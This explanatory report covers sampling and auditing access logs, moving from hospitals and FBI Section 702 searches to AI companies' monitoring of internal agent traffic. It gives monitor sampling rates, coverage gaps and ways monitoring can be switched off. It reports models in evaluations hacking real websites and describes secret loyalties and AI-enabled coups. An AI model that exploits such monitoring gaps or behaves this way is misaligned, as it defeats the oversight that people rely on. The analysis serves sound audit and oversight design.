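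An unexplained access isn't necessarily improper. Nurses who help with drips throughout the hospital had many unexplained accesses because the data did not record why each nurse had treated a patient. Records can also arrive late. Fabbri said in Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says* that a doctor may not write a note until 24 hours after seeing a patient, so software that runs the same evening would miss the reason for the access.

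More data can fill some of the gaps. Fabbri and Lefevre (2013), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, added patients' diagnoses as another source of reasons. A slide in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017) advertises a commercial version that the seller says filters out 95–99% of accesses. Even if software explained 94% of a log as large as Michigan's, it would leave 270,000 accesses a week unexplained. Reviewers would still have to sample those, and should also sample some of the explained ones to catch false explanations.

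### Testing a stated purpose

Police forces can ask officers to give a reason when they search a database or the records of a licence-plate reader, a camera system that stores which vehicles passed and when. Suppose two officers each search for a van's movements. One types "investigation". The other types "Case 1147, burglary in Mill Road, 3 March. Witness saw this van leave at about 22:30. Checking its route that night." A reviewer can apply the same four tests to both entries.

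| Test | "Investigation" | "Case 1147 …" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | No. It would fit almost any search that an officer makes. | Yes. It names the crime, the vehicle's connection to it and the night in question. |
| Does an independent record support it? | The reviewer has nothing to look up. | The case file contains a witness statement that another officer took before the search. |
| Does the query fit it? | The reviewer can't tell. | Yes. The officer searched for that van from 21:00 to midnight. |
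| Does the phrase recur across unrelated queries? | Yes. The officer used it for 212 different vehicles that month. | No. It appears on three searches, all for the same van. |

The useless entry means that the reviewer has to ask the officer for the reason, and that the force has gained nothing from its reason field. It doesn't prove that the officer did anything wrong. If most of a unit's entries look like this, the force should change the form or retrain the unit before it draws conclusions about individuals.

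Whether a supporting record is independent depends on who made it and when. An officer who wants to follow a former partner could open a case himself to justify the search, or add a line to an old case afterwards. The reviewer should therefore check the record's author and date as well as its existence. Independent records are harder to find for early work, such as following up a phone tip, so a force may have to accept a note that the officer made minutes before the search.

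Testing fit takes the most work because the reviewer has to read the query itself, but it can catch problems that the other tests miss. If the second officer had searched for the van's movements over six months, his reason would still be specific and the case real, but the search would go far beyond both. In the year to April 2025, reviewers of FBI searches found 12 US-person queries where staff had received approval for a narrowed search, such as one limited to certain case files, but ran it without the limits. In another 37, staff had a sound reason but mistyped the search term. Reviewers could not have found either kind of error from the written reasons alone.

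Software can run the recurrence test on the whole log. It should count how many unrelated people, vehicles or cases share a phrase, rather than how many searches do, because a large investigation may properly produce hundreds of searches with the same text. A simple count can miss repeated reasons if staff change a few words each time or have a language model write them. Software that compares meaning would catch some of these. Auditors should give little weight to a fluent, varied entry that no independent record supports.

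A careful liar can pass all four tests. An officer working on a real burglary could add his former partner's car to a list of suspect vehicles and then search for it. The purpose record makes that harder, because he would have to falsify a case file that his colleagues also read.

### Reasons for AI projects and agent tasks

A company could not sensibly ask staff to give a reason for every AI prompt. At the hypothetical company with 120,000 queries a day, spending 15 seconds typing each reason would take 500 hours of staff time daily. The Buenos Aires results suggest that many entries would be worthless. Researchers also often can't say in advance where their questions will lead, because one surprising answer determines the next prompt. An agent may also make hundreds of requests that no person wrote.

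The company can instead record a purpose for a project, or for a grant of access that expires on a set date, as some companies do with helpful-only models. Each session then carries the project's number. For a team that tests hacking ability, the record might read:

- Question: can the new model find and exploit memory errors in the six programs on the test list?
- Model: the helpful-only version, on isolated machines.
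- People: three named testers, and any agents that they start.
- Not covered: other software, or any connection outside the test network.
- End date: 30 November.
- Approved by: a manager from another team.

A reviewer who draws one of the team's sessions can apply the same four tests. The test plan and the approval are independent records, and the list of programs shows whether the session fits. If an agent scanned a seventh program, the reviewer knows that it went beyond the project, and the log should show whether a tester told it to.

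Exploratory work will sometimes go beyond what the record describes, for good reasons. The team can then add a dated amendment before it starts the new work, leaving the original text unchanged. The company might also ask for a new reason at a few points where the risk rises, such as when someone opens customer data, switches to a less restricted model or gives an agent access to the internet. Limiting the requests to a few points would keep them rare enough for staff to take them seriously.

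Access should end automatically when the grant does. The FBI's approvals for US-person searches last at most 180 days, and reviewers found two sensitive searches that staff ran after the approval expired. A long grant also gives staff more time to drift from its purpose, so a renewal should require a new account of what the team has done and what it still needs.

A long agent task resembles an FBI batch job because one bad decision can cause many improper actions. Justice Department reviews traced tens of thousands of improper queries between 2019 and 2021 to batch jobs. The FBI has required a lawyer's approval for every batch job since September 2023, and reviewers have since found only two queries in such jobs that failed the legal standard. The number of batch jobs also fell from 51 in the spring of 2022 to 5 in the spring of 2025, so the approval requirement may have worked partly by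 discouraging staff from running them. An AI company could require a second person's approval for the riskiest agent tasks, but requiring it for every task would probably use up much of the time that agents save.

Explanation-based auditing could also reduce the number of reasons that staff have to type. If an engineer's agent edits a file, software could look for a work ticket that links the file to the engineer. This should work best for coding, where tickets and file histories already exist. It would be less useful for open-ended conversations, which have nothing like a patient's name to connect them with other records.

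### Purposes that allow too much

A project record loses its value if its stated purpose is too broad. "Improving model safety" would cover the hacking tests, but also a request for a nerve agent recipe or a search through colleagues' private chats for signs of disloyalty. A reviewer can measure how broad a purpose is by adapting the Michigan researchers' fake accesses. She takes 50 random requests from other teams and counts how many the stated purpose would have justified. If "improving model safety" fits 35 of them and the six-program test fits one, she can learn very little about the team's own requests from the broad purpose.

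A purpose can also be narrow and well documented but still wrong. Suppose a government official uses an agency's AI system to plan her party's election campaign and writes that in the reason field. Her entry is specific, the campaign is real and the queries fit it. To reject the purpose, the reviewer needs a separate rule about which purposes are permitted.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, proposes some rules of this kind. It recommends that governments set rules for legitimate use that keep government AI from serving partisan interests, prevent any one person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and require governments to buy military AI from several providers. It also recommends that AI companies make their models follow the law, and make models used in AI research refuse to help anyone get around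 security or build in secret loyalties, which lead a model to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone.

Broad purposes permit almost anything. An official could describe campaign work as "explaining government policy", and an executive could describe nearly any use of a model as research. Requiring staff to follow the law adds little restriction. In one of Forethought's own scenarios, a company trains an AI engineer to obey all legal instructions, and managers can then lawfully tell it to insert secret loyalties into the next generation of models.

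The rules that forbid a particular act are easier to apply than those that refer to interests or purposes. A reviewer who finds a request to disable a security control or hide a loyalty in training data doesn't have to decide whether the stated purpose was sincere. She must still check whether the request was part of an authorised test, since safety researchers sometimes deliberately build models with hidden loyalties. A company could list these acts in its usage rules and require a named approver for each exception. Other rules need different evidence. An auditor would have to count the military systems under each person's command to find out whether anyone directs too many, and purchasing records would show how many providers a government uses.

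## Choosing how many records to review, and which

An organisation with a complete log and good purpose records still has more records than people can read. It has to set a sampling rate (the share of logged records that reviewers select) and decide whether to use the same rate for every user. A rate that would almost certainly expose someone who snoops habitually can have little chance of catching someone who breaks the rules once.

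### How likely a sample is to catch someone

Suppose an employee makes *k* improper queries in a year, and reviewers draw each record in the log with probability *r*, independently of the others. They miss any one of her improper records with probability 1 − r, and they miss all of them with probability (1 − r)^k. The chance that they draw at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − r)^k.

This chance reaches 95% when (1 − r)^k falls to 0.05, which happens when k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r). She would have to make 11 improper queries at a sampling rate of 25%, 59 at 5%, and 1,497 at 0.2%.

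Sampling is much better at catching habits than single acts. An employee who looks up a former partner twice a week makes about 100 improper queries a year. Reviewers who sample 5% of queries will almost certainly draw at least one of them, but at 0.2% the chance is only 18%. If an engineer asks once for exploit code and sells it, the chance that reviewers draw that query is 5% at the higher rate and 0.2% at the lower one. No sampling rate that people could keep up with gives good protection against a theft that takes one query, so an organisation has to rely on access control or a monitor to stop or detect it.

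The reviewer also has to recognise the improper record after drawing it. If she does so with probability *s*, each improper record leads to a finding with probability rs, and the chance of at least one finding is

1 − (1 − rs)^k.

The table shows how many improper records it takes to reach a 95% chance of a finding.

| Sampling rate | If reviewers recognise every breach | If they recognise half |
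|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 23 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,995 |
| 0.02% | 14,978 | 29,956 |

Halving *s* does about as much damage as halving *r*, so a manager who halves the time spent on each record in order to review twice as many may gain nothing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives a reason to think *s* can be low. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, usually asks the user before running a command the user has not already allowed. Anthropic considers this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and users have stopped being careful. Reviewers who read hundreds of proper records in a row could lose concentration in the same way.

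The formula assumes that each improper query reviewed gives the reviewers an independent chance of catching the employee. But suppose she has a cover story that is equally likely to fool them every time or never. The chance of catching her can't exceed 50%, however many records they review. If she makes 59 improper queries and the sampling rate is 5%, the formula with s = 50% gives a 78% chance of a finding, while the true chance is about 48%.

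Reviewers can also draw whole agent sessions instead of single records. A session with 400 improper requests then gives them only one chance to find it, so *k* is 1. Reading the whole session may make up for this, since a reviewer is more likely to recognise a theft when she can see all the steps that led to it.

### What a clean sample allows

Suppose reviewers draw 300 records at random and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of the log is improper, the chance of drawing 300 proper records is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. If the share were higher, at least 95% of such samples would contain an improper record, so auditors usually take 1% as the upper limit for the improper share.

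The same calculation gives a limit of about 3/n for any clean sample of *n* records, because ln 0.05 is almost −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At the hypothetical company where staff make 120,000 queries a day, a limit of 1% could still mean as many as 1,200 improper ones. A clean sample of 3,000 records lowers the limit to 0.1%, and one of 30,000 lowers it to 0.01%, but at two minutes a record the larger sample takes 1,000 hours to read.

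The size of the log hardly affects this limit as long as the log is much larger than the sample. If 300 sampled records are all clean, the limit is about 1% whether the log holds 100,000 records or 100 million. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor way to set sample size. If reviewers had to read 1% of every team's log, they would read only 20 records from a team with 2,000, and even if all 20 were clean, the limit on the improper share would be nearly 14%.

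If reviewers miss some improper records, the upper limit on the share of records that are improper rises to about 3/(ns), where n is the number of records reviewed, all apparently clean, and s is the fraction of improper records that reviewers recognise. For example, if reviewers recognise only half of the improper records they read and find none in 300, the limit is about 2%.

An estimate based on a few findings is also less precise than it looks. Four improper records in a sample of 500 give an estimate of 0.8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2%. If the next quarter's sample contains seven, the increase could easily be due to chance and isn't good evidence that conduct has become worse.

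### Why random queries miss light users

A random sample of queries comes mostly from heavy users. Suppose that in one quarter 950 staff use an ordinary model and make 190,000 queries, or 200 each. Another 50 people use a helpful-only model and make 1,000 queries, or 20 each. If reviewers draw 500 records at random from the combined log, they will get about 2.6 from the helpful-only group on average, and about one time in 14 they will get none.

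Because every query has the same chance of review, users who send fewer queries are less likely to have any of them reviewed. An ordinary user has a 41% chance that reviewers read at least one of her queries during the quarter. The chance is only 5% for someone with the helpful-only model, although that person can ask for far more dangerous things.

To correct this, the organisation can divide the log into strata and sample each at its own rate. In this example, reviewers could read 400 records from the ordinary model (about 0.2%) and 100 from the helpful-only one (about 10%), which takes no more time than before. Reviewers would then have a 95% chance of drawing at least one improper query from a helpful-only user who had made about 29 of them, compared with over 1,100 under the plain random sample.

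The organisation should also set a minimum number of records to review per user, because use within a stratum is often uneven. If one tester had made 600 of the 1,000 helpful-only queries, a random sample of 100 would contain about 60 of hers and none from many of her colleagues. Drawing two records at random from each of the 50 users avoids this and still gives a sample of 100.

Unequal sampling rates distort the overall figures unless the auditor corrects for them with weights. A record's weight is the number of records it represents, which is the size of its group divided by the number of records reviewers read from that group.

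| Stratum | Queries | Records read | Weight | Improper records found | Estimated improper queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 190,000 | 400 | 475 | 2 | 950 |
| Helpful-only model | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 191,000 | 500 | | 12 | 1,050 |

Without weights, 12 findings in 500 records would suggest that 2.4% of all queries were improper. The weighted estimate is 1,050 out of 191,000, or 0.55%. The unweighted figure is too high by a factor of more than four because reviewers deliberately read a larger share of the riskier stratum.

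The single weight of 10 is correct only because each helpful-only user made 20 queries. If one user had made 100 queries and another four, and reviewers had read two from each, the first user's records would each have a weight of 50 and the second user's a weight of 2.

Weighting corrects the estimate but doesn't make it precise. The two findings from the ordinary model account for 950 of the estimated 1,050 improper queries, and a third finding would have added 475. The 95% interval for that model runs from roughly 100 to 3,400 improper queries. If the organisation needs a more precise overall estimate, it has to review more of the ordinary model's records, even though they carry less risk.

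It is usually better to reserve separate strata for the few kinds of use that could do serious harm than to add strata for contractors, new staff, each tool and each office. If an auditor divides 500 records equally among 20 strata, each gets only 25. Finding no improper queries among those 25 is still consistent with an improper share as high as about 11% in that stratum.

### Random, risk-based and triggered selection

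Reviewers can also use information about individual records to decide which ones to read.

| Selection | How reviewers choose a record | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance, at the same rate throughout a stratum | Estimates how common breaches are, including kinds that nobody expected | Most records are proper, so each finding takes a lot of reading |
| Risk-based | By chance, at a higher rate if the record has risky features | Puts more reading where the harm could be greatest | Depends on the organisation's guess about what is risky |
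| Triggered | Because a rule, a monitor or a complaint picked it out | Finds particular breaches quickly | Gives no information about breaches that set off no trigger |

Risky features might include a model with fewer safeguards, access to customer data or a user who has just resigned. As long as every record has a known, nonzero chance of selection, the auditor can still use weights to estimate the overall breach rate. If she sets the chance to zero for records that look safe, she can't estimate from the sample how many breaches they contain.

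Risk scores can also reinforce themselves. If reviewers concentrate on one unit, they will find more breaches there because they read more of its records. If the organisation then raises the unit's risk score, reviewers will read even more of its records. It helps to compare breaches per record reviewed rather than total breaches, and to review a random sample chosen without using the scores.

Triggered reviews produce the most findings per hour, but auditors should report them separately. If reviewers read 200 records that a monitor flagged and find 60 improper, the 30% is the share of the monitor's alerts that were correct, not the share of all staff queries that break the rules. If all 200 are proper, the rule of three doesn't apply either, because the flagged records are not a random sample.

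### How staff respond to the audit

The calculations so far treat the number of improper queries as fixed, but staff may change their behaviour once they learn how the audit works. If reviewers never read the billing team's records, an employee who wants to misuse a model can ask a friend in billing to run the queries.

An audit game is a mathematical model of this contest. In *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), an auditor can inspect only one of several targets, such as accesses to patients' records. She chooses the probability of inspecting each target and the severity of the punishment. An employee then picks the violation that benefits him most. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it.

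The employee's expected gain from violating target *i* is

p(i) × (A(i) − x) + (1 − p(i)) × U(i),

where p(i) is the probability of inspection, U(i) is his gain if nobody inspects the target, A(i) is his gain before punishment if the auditor does inspect it, and x is the punishment on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor is worse off when an outsider, such as a journalist, discovers a violation than when she finds it herself. Harsh punishments also cost her something even if she never uses them, because fear makes the organisation a worse place to work.

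A simple case shows how inspection and punishment depend on each other. Suppose an employee who is caught gains nothing from the violation, so A(i) = 0, and one who obeys the rules also gains nothing. The audit then deters him if

p(i) ≥ U(i) / (U(i) + x).

Suppose snooping on a customer is worth 0.1 to an employee and selling exploit code is worth 0.6. If the punishment is 0.9, the auditor can deter both by inspecting the first target with 10% probability and the second with 40%. If the punishment is 0.2, the required probabilities rise to 33% and 75%. These add up to 108%, but the probabilities for a single inspection can't total more than 100%, so the auditor can't deter both.

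Blocki and colleagues show that, apart from some special cases, the best plan is for the auditor either to inspect a target just enough to make it no more tempting than the violation the employee would otherwise choose, or not to inspect it at all. This deters people efficiently, but it conflicts with the need to estimate how common breaches are. The auditor should still review a small random sample of the records that the plan leaves out, in case she has misjudged what tempts people.

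The model assumes the employee knows the inspection probabilities. Publishing them does not weaken the plan, because he still can't predict which records the auditor will draw. Blocki and colleagues compare this to cryptography, where a good method stays secure even if everyone knows how it works. An AI company could tell staff its sampling rates while keeping the details of its monitors confidential, as Delaney and colleagues advise. But staff who learn that the rate is very low may feel safer breaking the rules. At a rate of 0.2%, even the maximum punishment of 1 deters only violations worth 0.002 or less to the employee.

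In practice an organisation has several reviewers, and some of them can't read everything. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to cover this. A manager might audit only the people who report to her, for example, or separate teams might handle privacy and finance. If only a few reviewers can open a group of records, the inspection probabilities for that group can't add up to more than the number of records those reviewers can inspect. Suppose a company has cleared two people to read helpful-only transcripts, and each has time for 50 a quarter. The sample of 100 in the earlier example would take all their time, and hiring reviewers without clearance would not raise the inspection rate.

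Hospitals are a leading example in both papers, but the experiments in the second measured how fast a computer can find a plan. Blocki and colleagues rewrote the problem, which made the calculation up to three times faster for audit games and over 100 times faster for security games, a related class of problems that don't involve choosing a punishment. Faster calculation makes such plans more practical for large organisations, but it is not evidence that they reduce snooping in hospitals.

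The model also requires the auditor to know what each violation is worth to her staff, which she can only guess. It assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they inspect. If they recognise only half, the auditor has to inspect twice as often, so the 40% in the example becomes 80%. The model does not apply to carelessness, since someone who pastes confidential records into the wrong tool by mistake has not weighed the risk of getting caught.

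### Warnings at the moment of access

An auditor can sometimes deter more people with the same number of inspections if the system warns users when they open a record or send a request. Suppose an employee gains 0.3 from a violation if he isn't caught and loses 0.9 if he is. The auditor would have to inspect 25% of such accesses to deter him, but only has time for 10%. Without warnings, he expects to gain 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so he commits the violation.

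Now suppose the system picks 40% of these accesses at random and warns the employee that an auditor may review the access. He can then continue or back out. The auditor inspects only accesses that carried a warning, so she inspects 25% of them. An employee who sees the warning no longer expects to gain anything by continuing, so the audit now deters him in 40% of cases, up from none.

The auditor can't warn everyone. If the system showed the message on 80% of accesses, she could inspect only 12.5% of those, and the employee would again expect to profit by ignoring it. He also knows that he is safe when no warning appears, so the system has to make the same choice each time he opens a given record. Otherwise he could defeat the scheme by reopening the record until the message went away.

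Honest staff also see the warnings, and in an emergency, a nurse who backs out of a patient's record because of one could do more harm than a snoop. Staff who see the message many times a day may also learn to ignore it, as the doctors in Buenos Aires may have done when they picked the quickest reason on the list. At an AI company, nobody may see a warning that appears while an agent is working overnight. It would be better to warn the employee when she starts the agent on a task or asks for a less restricted model.

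To estimate how common breaches are, the auditor still needs a random sample that includes accesses without a warning. If she tells staff about this sample, they can no longer be sure that an access without a warning will go unreviewed.

### The rates that AI companies publish

The most detailed public rates come from Anthropic, and they measure how much internal traffic a program reads. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that for more than 90% of its employees, a Claude model acting as supervisor ran on at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced. The share of actions checked was higher, because each time the supervisor ran, it also looked at all the earlier actions in the session. A fairly small minority of employees had opted out, for instance because they worked with customer data and the supervisor could not yet provide the privacy protection that data needed.

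The supervisor looked for misaligned actions, meaning harmful things the model did on its own initiative. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm and summarized the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or roughly one for every 500 flagged cases.

Anthropic also describes security monitoring, which looks for outside attackers and malicious insiders by watching activity on its servers and employees' computers. Other monitors screen for particular kinds of misuse, such as work on biological weapons, and cover much but not all of the internal traffic. These systems are closer to an audit of staff than the supervisor is, but Anthropic doesn't give their sampling rates.

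The company's second risk report, in August 2026, divided the rates by type of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, lists five rates for two monitors. One monitor reads only what the model wrote, including its extended thinking before an answer, and the other also reads the prompt. In the table below, a scaffold is the software that lets a model work as an agent. The last column uses the formula from earlier in this section to show how many improper records would give a 95% chance that the monitor reads at least one.

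| Type of traffic | What the monitor reads | Share that it reads | Improper records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking output from common agent scaffolds | Output only | All | 1 |
| Extended-thinking output with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 59 |
| Tool calls with a significant effect, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% | 11 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 1,497 |
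| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently | 14,978 |

A monitor that reads everything from common scaffolds doesn't have access to the employee's request, so it may detect an agent writing exploit code without showing whether a person asked for it. The monitor that reads the prompt is better suited to judging staff, though its highest rate is 25%. Most ordinary conversations with a model probably fall into the last row, where an employee could make improper requests every day for years without the monitor reading any of them.

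According to the blog post, about half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches the second monitor. Software then filters the results, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. Anthropic acknowledged that the system did not cover all agent use and that there were simple ways to switch it off. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic that it sampled at 0.2%.

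Some of these rates may already be out of date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, announced that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. Extending monitoring to most kinds of use does not necessarily mean that software reads most of the records, since a kind of use would count as covered even if software read only a 0.2% sample of its records.

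OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that its monitor covers all standard internal deployments of coding agents. If so, the sampling rate for that traffic would be close to 100%, and catching a problem would depend almost entirely on how well the monitor recognises it.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that neither company's published tests settle that question. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person.

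In tests in February, Anthropic found that its supervisor flagged 91% of 187 subtle attacks that the company had constructed, 98% of another 46 and all of a simpler set of 37. It also caught all five attacks that staff had made by editing real sessions. That last test was the most realistic but the smallest, and a monitor that misses 45% of such attacks would still catch five out of five about one time in 20. The tests did not include the second model, which removes false alarms.

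The stages after sampling can greatly reduce the chance of finding a breach, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a monitor reads 25% of records and flags 90% of the improper ones among them. A filter keeps half of those, and people have time to read half of what remains and recognise 80% of the breaches they read. The chance that an improper record leads to a finding is then 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4.5%. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one finding would take 66 improper records, compared with 11 if every sampled improper record led to a finding.

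Anthropic's tests also used attacks by a model, so they don't show how often the supervisor would notice an employee who uses a well-behaved model for a bad purpose.

### Whether software should read everything

If software can read a record for a fraction of a penny, an organisation may have little reason to sample. Full machine review sets *r* to 100%, so the software could catch even a theft that takes a single query. It also treats light users the same as heavy ones. People can manage full review only for small logs, such as the few thousand US-person queries a year that the Justice Department now audits.

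Anthropic used a model to review every record after it discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for eleven months on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. The same fault had stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so the company ran Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the users had typed in that period, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts out of about 133 million exchanges. A random sample would have missed nearly all of them, because even a million exchanges would probably have contained only about nine.

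Flagging left a manageable number of transcripts for people to read. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* reports that 757 of the flagged transcripts came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the system. Reviewers read those 62 and a sample of 30 of the tests, and found no clearly worrying misuse. Concentrating on the 62 made sense because the review concerned contractors, but an audit of staff would start with the 757 from Anthropic's own teams.

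To estimate how many dangerous exchanges Sonnet 5 missed, people would have to read a sample of the exchanges it passed. Even if they read 3,000 and found none dangerous, as many as 0.1% of all the exchanges it passed, or 133,000, could still be dangerous. The main reason to believe there were far fewer is that Sonnet 5 is probably good at recognising dangerous biology, which only a separate test can confirm.

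Software also finds only what someone has set it to look for. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that in three cases they hacked real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large-scale review of its stored records, which nobody had searched in full for this problem before.

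False alarms create another limit. Suppose that 12 of the 120,000 daily queries at the hypothetical company are improper, and that a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of proper queries. It will flag about 1,200 proper queries and 11 improper ones a day. Reading all of these at two minutes each would take about 40 staff hours a day, and fewer than one in 100 would be improper. If reviewers have time for only a tenth of the flagged queries, they will have to sample them.

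When an automated monitor is inexpensive enough to run on every query, auditors only need to sample the queries that people read to check the monitor. They can stratify this sample by the monitor's score. In the example below, a monitor scores all 191,000 queries from the earlier company, and people read 700 of them.

| Monitor's score | Records | Read by people | Improper records found | Weight | Estimated improper |
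|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 200 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Low | 180,000 | 300 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Total | 191,000 | 700 | 64 | | 500 |

The monitor appears to give a high score to 300 of about 500 improper queries, or 60%, but the true share could be as low as 13%. Reviewers found nothing improper in 300 low-scoring records, yet by the rule of three, up to 1% of that stratum, or 1,800 queries, could still be improper. Reading more high-scoring records would do little to narrow this range. If people read 3,000 low-scoring records, which would take about 100 hours, and still find nothing, the limit falls to 180 queries, and the share of improper queries that get a high score is probably at least 44%.

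## Rotating reviews so that every unit is reached

A random sample of the whole log can give a fair estimate for an organisation but still contain too few records to judge any one unit. If reviewers draw 500 records from a company with 56 offices of equal size, they get about nine from each. Many organisations therefore rotate their reviews, examining a few units in depth before moving on to others.

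Reviewing a unit in depth takes time. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, department lawyers reviewing an FBI field office send questionnaires to the staff who ran the searches and interview them and their supervisors. They also train the office, brief its leaders and write a report. Some of that work takes as long in an office with 50 searches as in one with 5,000. Rotating reviews keeps the workload manageable but leaves some units unreviewed for a while. The schedule determines how long those units wait and whether their staff know they won't be reviewed in the meantime.

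### Three ways to choose the next units

An organisation with 56 offices and enough reviewers for 28 reviews a year could use a fixed two-year cycle, visiting half the offices in odd years and the other half in even years. No office would go more than one calendar year without a visit, but staff at an office reviewed in 2026 would know that nobody will come in 2027.

The reviewers could instead draw 28 offices at random each year, regardless of whom they visited before. Each office then has a 50% chance of review every year and is never safe, but some offices will miss several draws in a row. The expected number that miss *t* years running is

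56 × (1/2)^t,

which gives 14 offices after two years and 7 after three. Even after six years, there is a better than even chance that at least one office has had no review.

A random draw with a maximum gap avoids both problems. Reviewers first visit every office that has missed two years running, then fill their remaining places by lot. Let *x* be the chance that an office outside the compulsory group misses this year's draw. Each year starts with 28 offices that had a review last year, 28x that have missed one year and 28x² that have missed two. Together these make up all the offices, so

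28 × (1 + x + x²) = 56,

and *x* is about 0.62. On average, about 11 reviews a year are compulsory. The other 17 go at random to the remaining 45 offices, each of which has a 38% chance.

| Schedule | Chance of another review the next year | Offices that have missed two years running | Offices that have missed three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed two-year cycle | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Independent random draw | 50% | 14 | 7 |
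| Random draw with at most two missed years | 38% | About 11 | 0 |

The third schedule only works if reviewers have time to spare. If the organisation allowed just one missed year, all 28 places would be compulsory and the schedule would turn back into the fixed cycle. Staff in an office that has missed two years also know that it will be reviewed in the third. This is less of a problem than knowing they are safe from review, because it gives them a reason to be careful and they cannot change what the log already contains.

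### How far back each review looks

How easily an employee can exploit a fixed review cycle depends on which records the reviewers can sample. If they visit every two years and can sample everything since their last visit, they can still find misuse from the year without a visit, although possibly a year late. If they sample only the latest 90 days, they can draw from about 12% of the two-year period, and an employee who knows this can wait until they have gone before misusing the system.

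The Justice Department generally read a 90-day snapshot of each FBI office's searches, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board, a US agency that checks whether counter-terrorism programmes respect privacy, has not voted on this staff report. The department gave priority to large offices with many investigations, so it audited some small ones only every four years. For those offices, a 90-day snapshot covers about 6% of the four years.

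Reviewers who can't read the whole interval could choose 90 days from it at random, so staff wouldn't know which weeks would be reviewed. To do this under the third schedule above, the organisation would have to keep its log for more than three years.

### The FBI under rotating review

For several years after Congress created Section 702 in 2008, the Justice Department's audits found no significant problems with the FBI's searches. From about 2016, they found a growing number of improper searches. The department attributed many of these to "fundamental misunderstandings" of the legal standard, which requires that a search be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. Staff had often searched a whole list of names for one general reason, such as vetting, without asking whether each name met that standard.

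In October 2018, the surveillance court found that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches (the full opinion appears in The Intercept's *2018 FISC Ruling Shows How FBI Abused NSA Mass Surveillance Powers*, 2019). The FBI's records did not separate searches for US persons from the rest, so an auditor could not draw a sample of the searches that mattered most.

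More serious cases came to light in 2020 and 2021, after the FBI had changed its systems and training. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists searches, all without a proper factual basis, for:

- people whom police had arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020;
- people suspected of involvement in the breach of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021;
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign;
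- members of Congress.

Some of these were batch jobs. Reviewers could have missed all 19,000 donor searches if their rota had skipped the responsible office or the relevant 90 days. In 2023, the surveillance court called the FBI's recent results encouraging but noted that serious violations might have gone undetected because the department could examine only a fraction of the searches.

The department's reviews usually cover 20 to 30 field offices, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board warns that the resulting rates do not necessarily represent the whole FBI. From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29% of the searches reviewed broke the rules, largely because one analyst had misunderstood them. Without that analyst's errors, the rate would have been 1.61%, so the published figure depended heavily on whether the reviews included that analyst. The pandemic also limited the department's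 office reviews, which makes the low rates from that period harder to trust.

### A second audit office, inside the FBI

In August 2020 Attorney General William Barr authorised the FBI to set up an Office of Internal Auditing, headed by an assistant director. Its duties included routine audits of how the FBI used its surveillance powers. It began with samples covering Section 702 and material from surveillance under individual court orders.

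| Period of the searches | Searches in the sample | Share that met the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,159 | 82% |
| July 2021 to March 2022 | 558 | 96% |

The improvement is too large for chance to explain. Between the two periods, the FBI began requiring staff to opt in to searching Section 702 material and to get a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs. But the samples also differed, with searches for actual or presumed US persons making up 64% of the first and 80% of the second. Justice Department staff said the auditors also got better at applying the legal standard between the two audits, so some of the change may reflect how the auditors judged the searches.

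### Reviewing every US-person query

The 2024 law replaced sampling with full review for queries that staff mark as US-person queries. The Justice Department's lawyers get the logs each week and start reviewing the previous week's searches. They also review all batch jobs and politically or religiously sensitive searches every quarter.

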